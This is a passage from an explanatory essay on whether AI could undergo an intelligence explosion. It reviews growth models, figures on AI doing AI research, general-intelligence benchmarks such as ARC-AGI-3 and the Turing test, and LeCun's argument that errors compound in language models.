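The second premise depends on how people build the first human-level AI. Chalmers thinks they will probably use a method they can improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning seems to be such a method. Having children isn't, since parents can't produce a genius by trying harder. Brain emulation might not be either, because a faithful copy of a brain is only as intelligent as the original.

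For the third premise, Chalmers assumes that a gain in intelligence brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligence. On that assumption, if people build a system 10% more intelligent than themselves, it can build one 10% more intelligent than itself, and the 25th system in the series will be about 11 times as intelligent as people. But if the gain halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off only about 21% above the human level.

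Chalmers considered diminishing returns the most promising objection to the argument, but he didn't find it very plausible, because small differences in ability between people seem to make large differences to what they can design. That is a reason to doubt that returns fall off sharply just above the human level, but it is weak evidence about returns by the twentieth generation of AI systems.

### Speed, numbers and quality

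In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described three forms that superintelligence could take. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind can do, but much faster. At 100 times human speed, it would finish a year's work in under four days. A collective superintelligence is a large number of minds organised so that together they far outperform any group of people. A quality superintelligence thinks better than humans do, perhaps by as much as humans outthink chimpanzees.

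If software reaches the human level, the first two forms mostly require more hardware. Speed requires faster chips, or software that can spread a single line of thought across more chips. Running more copies may be enough for a collective, although someone still has to organise them.

OpenAI could run enough copies of an expert-level AI system to match about 20 million researchers, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), by Chan, Winter and colleagues including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about $10^{13}$ tokens (words or parts of words) a day. In a test on AI research tasks, models generated about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, or roughly one working day. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 20 million. The true number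 could be ten times higher or lower, and the estimate assumes that an expert-level system would cost no more to run than today's systems.

More hardware wouldn't necessarily produce the third form. Chan and colleagues accept that even a huge number of mediocre researchers might not replace one genius. Ord points out that in many economic models of an intelligence explosion, AI becomes cheaper to run, so there is more of it, but it doesn't become more intelligent. He calls this a "labour explosion" and treats it as a lower bound, since the AI could also work on improving its own intelligence.

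Superintelligence doesn't require an intelligence explosion. The human brain has to fit through a birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and it would be a remarkable coincidence if the best possible mind met those limits. Someone can therefore think that machines will eventually go far beyond humans but expect it to take centuries. *Against the singularity hypothesis* disputes the stronger claim that the general intelligence of artificial agents will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement and cause a break in human history.

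### When progress speeds up and when it slows down

An improvement in AI makes more research possible, but it often makes the next improvement harder to find, because researchers have already used the easier ideas.

Suppose that AI systems do all AI research, that their ability doubles in the first year, and that each doubling of ability also doubles how much research they do in a month. The time the next doubling takes then depends on how much more research it needs than the last one did:

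| Research needed, compared with the previous doubling | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times as much | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40 months |
| Twice as much | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 times as much | 12 months | 9 months | 7 months | 5 months |

In the top row, each doubling requires more than the last one supplied, so progress slows down. In the bottom row, it requires less, so progress speeds up. If the bottom row continued forever, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. That is impossible, so something outside the model would have to stop the doublings.

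Chan and colleagues use an equation that economists developed to study innovation:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = A^{1-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

$A$ is the quality of AI software and $E$ is the amount of research effort. The exponent $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress, and $\beta$ measures how much harder ideas become to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, $E$ grows in proportion to $A$. Each doubling of $A$ then multiplies the growth rate by $2^{\lambda}$, because there are more researchers, and divides it by $2^{\beta}$, because new ideas are harder to find. Progress speeds up if $\lambda$ is larger than $\beta$, that is, if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is above 1.

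Chan and colleagues used Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates from the history of three areas of AI research. The central estimates of $r$ are between 1.2 and 1.9, and the averages are $\lambda = 1.40$ and $\beta = 1.01$. With these values, doubling $A$ multiplies the growth rate by 2.64 and divides it by 2.01, so growth becomes 1.31 times as fast and the next doubling takes 76% as long. Better software currently doubles the efficiency of AI training about every 4.5 months. Starting from that rate, nine doublings would take about 17 months. Progress would then be more than ten times as fast as it is now, so a year's worth of today's progress would take about five weeks.

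The same estimates also allow the opposite result. Their 90% ranges are wide, and for two of the three areas they include values of $r$ below 1, in one case as low as 0.727. If $\lambda$ stays at 1.40 and $r$ is 0.727, then $\beta$ is about 1.93, and each doubling takes 1.44 times as long as the one before. The same nine doublings would take almost 22 years.

The average value of $\lambda$ is also odd because it is above 1, which means that twice as many researchers make more than twice as much progress. Ord describes $\lambda$ as at most 1, because researchers duplicate each other's work. If $\lambda$ is 1 and the ratio stays the same, the tenfold speed-up still takes only about 23 months, instead of 17.

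A more serious worry is that Ho and Whitfill's data come from years when computing power was also growing very fast. Some of the progress they credit to better ideas may have come from more chips, in which case the estimate of $r$ is too high. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also list reasons the estimate could be too low, such as that it leaves out improvements engineers make after a model's initial training.

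### Experiments, data and computing power

The calculation also leaves out everything researchers need besides ideas. An AI researcher with an idea usually has to train a model to find out whether it works, and thinking faster doesn't make the chips run faster.

How much this matters depends on whether researchers can test an idea on a small model and predict how it will work on a large one. If they can, a fixed stock of chips may be enough for an intelligence explosion. If useful experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone couldn't cause one. Nobody knows which is true. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is some evidence for the second possibility, because it brings large gains at large scale but fairly small ones at small scale.

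Training time is another limit, since a run can take three months or more. Ord shows that ability can't reach infinity on a fixed date, as it does in the bottom row of the table, unless the time needed to produce each new generation shrinks towards zero. He thinks a period of faster-than-exponential progress would probably end when developers could no longer shorten that time. Even if each generation took three months, gains of twofold, fourfold, eightfold and sixteenfold would increase ability about a thousandfold in a year.

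Some parts of the work may also improve much more than others. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) consider an AI system that needs two processes, each using half of the computing. If AI researchers get one process to need almost no computing but can't improve the other, the total falls by only about half, and then progress stops. They expect such "growth spurts" because AI will probably help most with problems whose answers are easy to check. They therefore also reject Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, since even a machine that could do all AI research might face returns too low for one.

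But AI may learn to do the remaining parts too. Chan and colleagues cite a model in which automation causes an explosion despite these bottlenecks, as long as it spreads quickly enough through both software and hardware research. They say, however, that there are no data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Data may limit some fields more than others. The supply of text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the present rate of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can also learn from their own successful attempts at a problem, but that method can't show whether a drug works. Self-improvement could therefore make AI extraordinarily good at mathematics, programming and AI research while medicine advances at closer to its usual speed.

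### Whether intelligence is a single scale

If a system can be strong in some abilities and weak in others, it is unclear what would increase in an intelligence explosion. François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, made a similar objection in a 2017 essay. He argued that intelligence is always specialised for particular problems and surroundings, and that most of what people can do comes from their civilisation and its tools. On this view, a brain in isolation couldn't make itself much more capable by thinking about its own design. He also observed that science has needed more and more researchers to keep up a roughly steady rate of progress.

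Chalmers had already tried to avoid relying on a single scale. His argument works with any capacity that helps to create systems with more of that capacity, as long as it goes along with other abilities we care about. Skill at AI research is the obvious candidate, but it is less certain that those other abilities would improve with it. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which are useful in the wider economy. The feedback loop needs only the narrow ones, so it could speed up without making AI much better at most jobs.

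A machine could still surpass us even if intelligence cannot be measured on a single scale. If it were better than people at mathematics, medicine, engineering, persuasion and nearly everything else, it would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. Chollet's point about civilisation also seems weaker against millions of AI researchers who can read each other's results than against one machine working alone. His observation about science is harder to answer, but it is a claim about returns, which we can express in the model as a high value of $\beta$.

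### Problems that are hard for any reasoner

Extra intelligence helps more with some problems than with others. In noughts and crosses, a superintelligence could only draw against a careful child. Extra intelligence also does little for some serious problems. In the seating problem from the proof about machine learning, each extra guest doubles the number of possible plans, so a host who checks every plan on a computer a thousand times as fast can invite only about ten more guests. Turing's limit on predicting whether programs stop applies to any computer, however intelligent.

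These limits apply to people as well, so they don't imply that the best possible reasoner is close to our level. The cases that matter may also be easier than the worst ones, as with the seating plans. AlphaFold learned from proteins that biologists had already studied, and it doesn't have to work for every conceivable molecule. The limits do count against the idea that a superintelligence could do anything it liked. Its advantage over us would be large in some fields and slight in others, and we often won't know which until a system attempts the work.

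### How much AI research AI already does

Companies now publish figures relevant to these arguments. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the company's staff used early chatbots to write short pieces of code, which they copied into their files by hand. Later, agents could write and edit whole files. Chan and colleagues cite company figures showing that AI's share of Anthropic's approved code rose from a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026.

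Writing code is only part of research, so Anthropic also estimates how much of its AI research and development Claude "leads", meaning that Claude does the work and people supervise it at a high level. This share rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. But Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, and leading a given share of tasks doesn't mean causing the same share of progress. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, which reports the company's safety tests, found no sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress.

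OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that between March and October 2026, the success rate of agents working alone rose from 23% to 46% on research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that take four to eight. The rate also varied widely with the kind of work. It was 79% for tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

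OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff. Taken literally, this means six people with agents do about as much work as ten without them. The agents would then make each person roughly 1.7 times as productive, which is useful but far short of an automated laboratory.

Easy problems may account for much of what agents have achieved so far. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an agent that improves an algorithm to a robot that helps with the apple harvest but can reach only the lower branches. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, gives an idea of how hard the remaining improvements are. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that 82 improvements had made the training 33 times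 faster. METR estimated that each further 1% speedup took people about 16 hours, spent mostly on ideas that failed. AI agents had made only small contributions.

### Whether the improvement sustains itself

AI can do a lot of research without causing an intelligence explosion. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would keep accelerating if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed fixed. They measure ability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They calculate from past trends that raising the score by one point takes about 15% more research effort. If each new point makes researchers at least 15% more productive, that gain provides the extra effort needed for the next point, and progress can sustain its own acceleration.

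They estimate that each point has raised engineers' productivity by about 9%, which compounds to a fourfold gain over 16 points. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, and Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that using Claude made them about four times as productive. Their productivity would have had to rise about ninefold to reach the threshold.

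The calculation is rough, and its result could be too high or too low. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers overestimated their gains, in which case the true figure is below 9%. But the 9% figure is an average over more than a year, and the latest points are probably worth more than the earlier ones. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The threshold also depends on trends that might not continue. Chan and colleagues similarly conclude that productivity gains haven't crossed the threshold yet but are probably approaching it.

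There is still little evidence that improvements build on each other. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wen, 2026), a survey of experiments, concludes that some systems can improve the way they make later changes to themselves, but only in limited settings, and that nobody has shown self-improvement that reliably accelerates. In November, researchers at six American universities reported that a model had edited its own weights. According to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), the best edit raised the model's score on a set of mathematics problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. However, each session started from the original weights, so no edit built on an earlier one, as Good's chain of machines would require.

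The best evidence of an actual speed-up comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's progress for 11 weeks with access to confidential research and data on unreleased models. Știrile ProTV's *Inteligența artificială începe să-și accelereze propria dezvoltare* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. METR was confident that larger training runs hadn't caused the acceleration. It thought AI might be responsible for about 80% of it, but called that figure uncertain. METR found no conclusive evidence of a major obstacle in the coming year, but said AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the essential stages of training entirely on its own.

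Some people in the industry go much further. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reported in August that leading developers thought machines were beginning to accelerate their own evolution, and a November forecast listed in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) puts the intelligence explosion in 2027. METR's finding that the pace has nearly doubled fits the claim of acceleration better than the forecast of an explosion, because the pace may settle at its new level. The companies' other resources have also been growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that staff at the leading AI companies has grown two- to threefold a year and the world's AI computing capacity more than threefold. It is hard to tell how much of the acceleration would remain if that growth stopped.

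## What controlled tests show

Much of the evidence of how fast AI is improving comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Most benchmarks cover one kind of work, such as programming. Researchers designed a few to measure general intelligence, and AI systems now do so well on some of these that people argue about what passing them means.

### The Turing test

Turing first described the imitation game with a man pretending to be a woman. He then replaced the man with a machine and asked whether the judge would be wrong as often as before. *Who are you?* (2026) points out that the numbers in the often quoted standard, that a machine passes if it fools 30% of judges in five minutes, come from Turing's prediction about machines around the year 2000, not from his criterion.

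In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), each judge chatted by text with a person and a machine at the same time, then said which was the person. Judges who can't tell the difference will pick the machine about half the time. With suitable prompts, three AI systems reached at least 50%, and judges did worse than chance with some systems. In the 2025 preprint of the study, judges picked GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time. According to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*, the models passed as human in conversations of five or 15 minutes.

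*Cultural Competence in Context* (Segersven and Henttonen, 2026) notes that these models passed only with an elaborate prompt written by the researchers, in tests conducted in English with American participants. In May 2026, Segersven and Henttonen ran a test in Finnish and had ChatGPT 5.2 write its own prompt from the instructions given to the human players. Games had no time limit and lasted 30 to 100 minutes. The pair expected the model to fail because it had probably seen much less Finnish than English, and because everyday spoken Finnish differs a lot from the written language. In an earlier study, even second-generation Finnish Somalis who grew up in Finland had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

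The model passed, meaning only that the judges didn't do significantly better than guessing. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 were wrong and three were unsure. With a sample this small, the result is also compatible with judges who would be right nearly two-thirds of the time.

Segersven and Henttonen also looked at how the judges decided. Most relied at least once on language, such as slang or a missing comma, and those judgments were wrong more often than right. They did better when they asked about memories and feelings, or probed for known weaknesses of language models. A judge who knew which clues to ignore might have recognized the same model as an AI. In another study, a language model knew climbers' slang but couldn't talk convincingly to climbers about fear.

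These experiments show that a language model can seem human to ordinary people in a text conversation, sometimes a long one. That would have impressed most researchers in 1950, but it is only a small part of what people mean by human-level AI. Jones and Bergen think their results raise questions about how well the test measures intelligence.

### Puzzles that test learning

Chollet, who doubted that intelligence could explode, also designed the best-known test of general intelligence. He argued in 2019 that skill is a poor measure of intelligence because a system can get it from enormous practice or data. If one student learns to drive in ten lessons and another needs a hundred, both can drive, but the first is better at learning. Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills.

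His test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC-AGI-1), consists of puzzles made of coloured grids. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. A simple rule might be to fill every hollow square with red. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas such as objects, shapes and symmetry. Every puzzle has a different rule, so memorising old answers doesn't help.

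People take about 30 seconds to solve an ARC puzzle, but computers did badly on these puzzles for years. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by Chollet and others at the ARC Prize Foundation, recounts how scores have changed. The winner of a 2020 contest scored about 20% with a program that tried huge numbers of possible rules. Language models that answered straight away scored poorly, no matter how much text they were trained on. Scores rose sharply in late 2024 with OpenAI's o1 and o3 models, which reasoned at length before answering.

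Some researchers doubted that this showed much about intelligence. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist in Valencia, told Science News that the test might only measure how well a model recognises images, since earlier models could solve similar puzzles when someone described the grids in words. o3 was also expensive to run. According to Chollet, it used about $30 of computing per puzzle in an efficient mode and about $3,000 in a less efficient one. The price has since fallen sharply. GPT-5.2 scored 52.9% on the harder ARC-AGI-2 for $1.90 per puzzle, according to the forum post *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, while human test-takers received $5 per puzzle plus a fee for showing up.

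ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, uses the same kind of grid, but people take about ten times as long to solve each puzzle. Its results also gave good evidence of contamination, which occurs when a system's training data includes the test or something very like it. Models receive the grids as numbers, and the foundation's prompt included neither the test's name nor any colours. Yet Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, matching ARC-AGI's colour code.

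Keeping the test puzzles secret doesn't fully solve this problem. A developer can have a model invent millions of similar puzzles, solve them and train on the correct solutions. The model then needs much less general ability to solve the secret ones. The foundation believes that something like this happened with both sets of puzzles, whether or not anyone intended it. OpenAI funded a math benchmark called FrontierMath and, according to Science News, had access to its test data while developing o3.

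### Games without instructions

For ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, the foundation replaced the puzzles with 135 small video games and kept 110 of them private. The player sees a grid of coloured cells and has at most seven actions, such as pressing a key or clicking on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, so the player has to experiment. The games are turn-based, so quick reflexes are no advantage.

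The score measures efficiency. If a typical person who completes a level needs $h$ actions and the AI system needs $a$, the system's score for that level is

$$S = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a maximum of 115%. A system that takes twice as many actions as a person gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a game with five levels the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15. Suppose a system completes the first three levels and takes twice as many actions as a person on each. These levels are worth 6/15 of the total, so it scores 25% of 6/15, or 10%. A low score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the system solved almost nothing.

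The launch scores were so low that this hardly mattered. The best was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. By July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8%. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported a score of 62.7% for Astra on the foundation's standard harness.

The foundation says people can solve 100% of the games, but this doesn't mean the average person can. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, about ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two had to finish it. Across the 25 public games, people finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten players finished one game, but only two of 14 finished another. The private games are harder.

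The efficiency standard is also fairly demanding, because $h$ is the median for players who completed the level and excludes those who got stuck. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games, well below a perfect score. OpenAI has an interest in making people's scores look low, but its estimate fits the foundation's completion figures.

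### One model, two harnesses

On the day it scored 62.7%, Astra also scored 99.9% on the private games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. The difference came mostly from what the software let the model remember.

The standard harness discards the model's private reasoning after every move. The model can carry forward notes that it writes in its reply, but it has to work out the rest again. The version OpenAI examined in July also dropped the oldest part of the record once the record passed 175,000 characters. The other harness, the Provider Adapter, keeps the private reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the record when it gets too long.

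ARC Prize tested Astra with both harnesses at several settings for how much the model reasons:

| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Astra scored higher at its lowest setting with the Provider Adapter than at any setting with the standard harness. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that this comparison mixes the two harnesses. With the standard harness, the increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still large.

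OpenAI's complaint about the standard harness is reasonable. People can remember their earlier reasoning as they play the games, and Astra also retains its reasoning when used in an OpenAI product. When OpenAI let Sol keep its reasoning and summarised the record, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. The higher score is probably the better guide to what Astra can do in practice, as Burnell and colleagues' advice to test whole systems implies. The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies because it treats them all alike. The foundation also thinks a future AGI should be able to manage with the standard harness.

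Neither setup gives Astra advice about the games. Some other harnesses do, and their results are much harder to interpret because they partly measure how clever the harness's designers were. Researchers at Duke University built one such harness after studying a few of the public games. It raised Claude Opus 4.6's score on a version of one game from 0% to 97.1%, but the model still scored 0% on another game.

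With the Provider Adapter, Astra needed fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels. The foundation had expected that an AI system able to solve the games would still need many more actions than people. In its notes, Astra invented a compact shorthand to keep track of the objects, their positions and the moves it planned. The foundation compares this shorthand to algebra.

The scoring rule counts only moves in the game, so the amount of thinking doesn't affect the score. The 99.9% run cost about $340 per game, while human testers received about $13 per game they attempted, plus a $5 bonus for each one they finished. People could still be considered more efficient if efficiency includes the cost of computing, though the $1.90 puzzles show how quickly this can change.

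### Ten abilities scored separately

The ARC-AGI tests focus on learning and reasoning in unfamiliar situations. Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, said in Information Age's *OpenAI says the AGI era is here, experts disagree* that ARC-AGI-3 leaves out many other aspects of AGI, and that there may never be a single test because the G stands for "general".

An alternative is to use a battery of tests, as *A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, does. Its ten components come from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which divides general intelligence into broad abilities, and divides those into narrower ones. Nearly all the major intelligence tests that psychologists give to individuals have drawn on this theory since about 2000. GPT-4, released in 2023, scored 27% overall, and GPT-5, released in 2025, scored a little under 60%.

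The separate scores are more useful than the totals because an average hides gaps such as GPT-5's zero for storing long-term memories. A person with that score would forget every new acquaintance and skill, and would find most jobs impossible, however good she was at mathematics.

But the zero depends partly on a rule against using external tools in this part of the test. Hendrycks and colleagues set the rule to stop a strength in one area from disguising a weakness in another, a workaround they call a "capability contortion". The forum post *A bad definition of AGI* objects that GPT-5's zero is no surprise under this rule, and that a real AGI might fail the test for the same reason.

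The dispute resembles the one about the harnesses. An AI system that looks things up in a file may have no long-term memory of its own, but a lawyer with good files can do her job even if she remembers little about last year's cases. Files help less with skills. People don't learn the violin by rereading their notes, and it isn't clear how much a model can learn that way either. For most purposes, running the memory tests with and without tools and publishing both scores would be more informative, as the foundation now does with its two harnesses.

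### Tests based on paid work

OpenAI defines AGI in terms of economically valuable work, and one way to test for that is to give AI agents real jobs. In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI released the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on projects that freelancers had been paid to complete, in fields such as design, architecture and video. Human reviewers decided whether a client would accept the agent's work. The best agent at the time succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. That result predates Opus 4.6, Sol and Astra, so it isn't evidence about what those models can do.

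Tests like this catch failures that shorter tests miss. A freelancer has to work out what the client wants, produce files that open properly and notice when something looks wrong, and one bad mistake can spoil an otherwise good project. David Rein of METR told Science News that the usual benchmarks "do not tell us much about capabilities in the real world", though they are reasonable for comparing models. For example, a model may pass the bar exam and still invent cases in a legal brief.

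But the pass rate can make agents look less useful than they are. An agent that completes 90% of every project scores zero, even if a person could finish the rest in an hour. A high pass rate also wouldn't show that an agent could find clients, negotiate a price or learn a new trade.

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, found that Astra's progress was uneven. According to TNW, Astra scored 61 on the company's general index at launch, the same as the model it replaced. Astra made up fewer answers on a knowledge test and did better at long office tasks, but it did worse on banking support, some scientific programming, and a test weighted by the economic value of the tasks. Artificial Analysis has since rebuilt the index with harder tasks, so the score is out of date, but the comparison still shows that a model can improve greatly on a test of general intelligence without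 getting better at everything else.

### Astra under rival tests

AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) compared the public evidence about Astra with tests researchers had proposed over several decades. Nvidia's chief executive and OpenAI's president had both suggested that AGI was here, but neither had named a test that would prove it. The society says no such test is generally accepted.

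The proposed tests require very different things:

- For the imitation game, a system has to pass as human in conversation. The society relies here on evidence from earlier GPT models, with no result for Astra itself.
- For the Lovelace Test, a system has to create something its designers can't account for. The evidence again comes from earlier models.
- For the coffee test, often attributed to the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine has to enter a stranger's home and make coffee, as Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?* describes it. Astra couldn't even attempt this without a robot.
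- Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed ten very different tasks. They would count success on at least eight as strong evidence of general intelligence.

The Lovelace Test made sense when programmers wrote the rules and could usually explain the output. They can't explain the output of large neural networks, so almost any such network would pass on a loose reading of the test. Someone who can't use her arms would fail the coffee test, but nobody would conclude that she lacks general intelligence.

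Astra's scores on ordinary benchmarks also vary. The society lists OpenAI's figures, which include 97.6% on the hardest FrontierMath problems, 72.6% on a test of operating a computer and 41.4% on AutomationBench. These scores make it hard to say that Astra performs at a single level. They don't show that it is better at mathematics than at using a computer, because the tests differ in difficulty and a score of 70% may be good or bad for a person.

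The society also warns against adding up the abilities of different systems. If one model proves theorems and another drives a car, that doesn't make either one general. OpenAI announced a proposed proof of a famous mathematical problem within days of the AGI claims, but a more capable internal model had produced it, and Astra only helped check it.

### What failing or passing establishes

A failed test shows what one system couldn't do with particular software on a particular date. In the spring of 2026, no leading model had scored even 1% on ARC-AGI-3, which tests whether a system can learn unfamiliar games. Within six months, Astra's result showed that a language model could learn one, and part of the earlier failure came from the harness. Showing that no machine could ever do something would take an argument about all possible machines, of the kind that Lucas and Penrose attempted.

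Passing a test is stronger evidence than failing one, because one success shows that something is possible. Landgrebe and Smith's claim that AI can deal only with what its training material covers looks weaker now that Astra has worked out dozens of games it was unlikely to have seen. They could answer that the games were all of one type and that Astra may have trained on similar ones. The foundation itself notes that the games, unlike most of life, have fixed rules and definite endings.

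When the foundation published its data on human players, it wrote that "we do not yet have AGI" and called the data "the receipt". Astra has since closed the gap with human players by the foundation's measure, but the foundation says it is "not claiming that it is AGI". These statements are consistent, because the foundation had said at the launch that a perfect score wouldn't prove AGI. The benchmark could therefore only count against a claim of AGI, as it did from March until September. The foundation is now considering harder tests, perhaps of open-ended invention.

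A test may not need replacing every time if its tasks aren't fixed in advance. *How to test for artificial general intelligence* proposes letting a judge design any experience she likes and keep it secret from the AI system and its human competitor until the test begins. Developers couldn't train on the tasks beforehand, and the judge could look for weaknesses that a fixed test misses. But different systems would face different tasks, so their scores would be hard to compare. The results would also depend on how well the judges chose their tasks, just as the Finnish results depended on which clues the judges trusted.

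## Experiments on the claimed limits of language models

Some researchers are confident that machines will reach human-level intelligence but think language models never will. In *Objective-Driven AI*, lecture slides from his time at Meta, LeCun (2024) predicted that machines would eventually surpass people in every field, but he called language models "doomed". He argued partly from a formula and partly from abilities he thinks these models lack, and researchers have tested both.

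### Errors that compound

A language model writes its answer one token at a time. LeCun supposes that each token has some probability $e$ of taking the answer outside the set of correct ones. The chance that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If $e$, the chance of an error at each token, is 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 37% of the time and one of 500 tokens less than 1% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to an agent that has to take 500 steps. LeCun wrote that the problem is "not fixable (without a major redesign)". According to PPC Land, he repeated the argument in September 2025.

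Nobody disputes the algebra in LeCun's argument that the errors of autoregressive models compound exponentially. *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists three assumptions behind it: the error rate is the same at every step, errors are independent of each other, and the model can't recover from them. *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) notes that LeCun has called independence a strong assumption.

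Correcting errors makes the biggest difference. If a model corrects nine errors in ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. It completes 100 steps about 90% of the time and 500 steps about 61% of the time. The chance of success still falls towards zero as the number of steps grows, but ten times as slowly.

The chance that a model is on track needn't fall to zero if the model can go back and correct its mistakes. Suppose it has a 1% chance of going off track at each step and, once off track, a 10% chance at each step of getting back. In the long run it will be on track about 91% of the time (0.10 divided by 0.11), however long the task is. Programmers work this way. Their code can be broken for most of the afternoon as long as it runs when they hand it in.

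Current models must make unrecoverable errors on far fewer than 1% of tokens. In the tests that Chan and colleagues used to estimate the size of an AI workforce, models generated about 500,000 tokens in a run. According to the formula, a run that long would succeed at least half the time only if models made fewer than one unrecoverable error per 700,000 tokens. The formula is also hard to reconcile with reasoning models, which write thousands of extra tokens before they answer and are more accurate on many problems as a result. If every token carried a fixed risk of ruining the answer, those extra tokens would make the answers worse.

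A model can correct an error only if something reveals it. METR's researchers read transcripts of failed runs for *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) and found that newer models adapted to their mistakes, while an early GPT-4 model tended to repeat them. But agents still struggled in settings without clear feedback. A programming agent can check its code by running tests, but an agent that writes a business plan may not find out for months that it misjudged the market.

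Coveney and Succi (2025), in *The wall confronting large language models*, make a related argument from scaling laws, the regular patterns by which models improve with more data and computing. They think reliability improves too slowly for language models to feasibly reach scientific standards this way. That may be true of a model working alone, but a model that writes mathematical proofs can submit each one to a proof-checking program and try again if it fails, so the proofs that pass can be much more reliable than the model's unchecked proofs.

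### Whether agents have a half-life

If errors compound, agents' success rates should fall predictably as tasks get longer. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Ord (2025) looked for this pattern in METR's results on 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

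Ord suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute of a task, measured by the time a human would need. Its success rate would then have a half-life, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and 6% of four-hour tasks. This would explain why an agent that can do a day's work half the time is less likely to complete two days' work, since it has to get through both days without failing.

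On Ord's model, an agent's 80% horizon, the length of task it completes 80% of the time, should be about a third of its 50% horizon, because $\ln 0.8 / \ln 0.5 \approx 0.32$. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR measured an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of about a quarter. Ord thought this was close enough, given the noise in the data. But METR found that 80% horizons were generally four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a larger gap than his model predicts.

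People didn't fit the constant failure rate model well either. They completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks. At a constant failure rate, they would have completed about 6% of the 12-hour tasks, but they completed more than 20%. They may have been better at correcting their mistakes.

Ord withdrew the hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (2026), after someone else fitted a more flexible curve to METR's data:

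$$S(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

Here $S(t)$ is the chance of completing a task of length $t$, and $h$ is the 50% horizon. If $k$ is 1, the failure rate is constant, as Ord had assumed. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. The estimates were below 1 for every model, at around 0.6, and about 0.37 for people. With these values the curve gives the following success rates:

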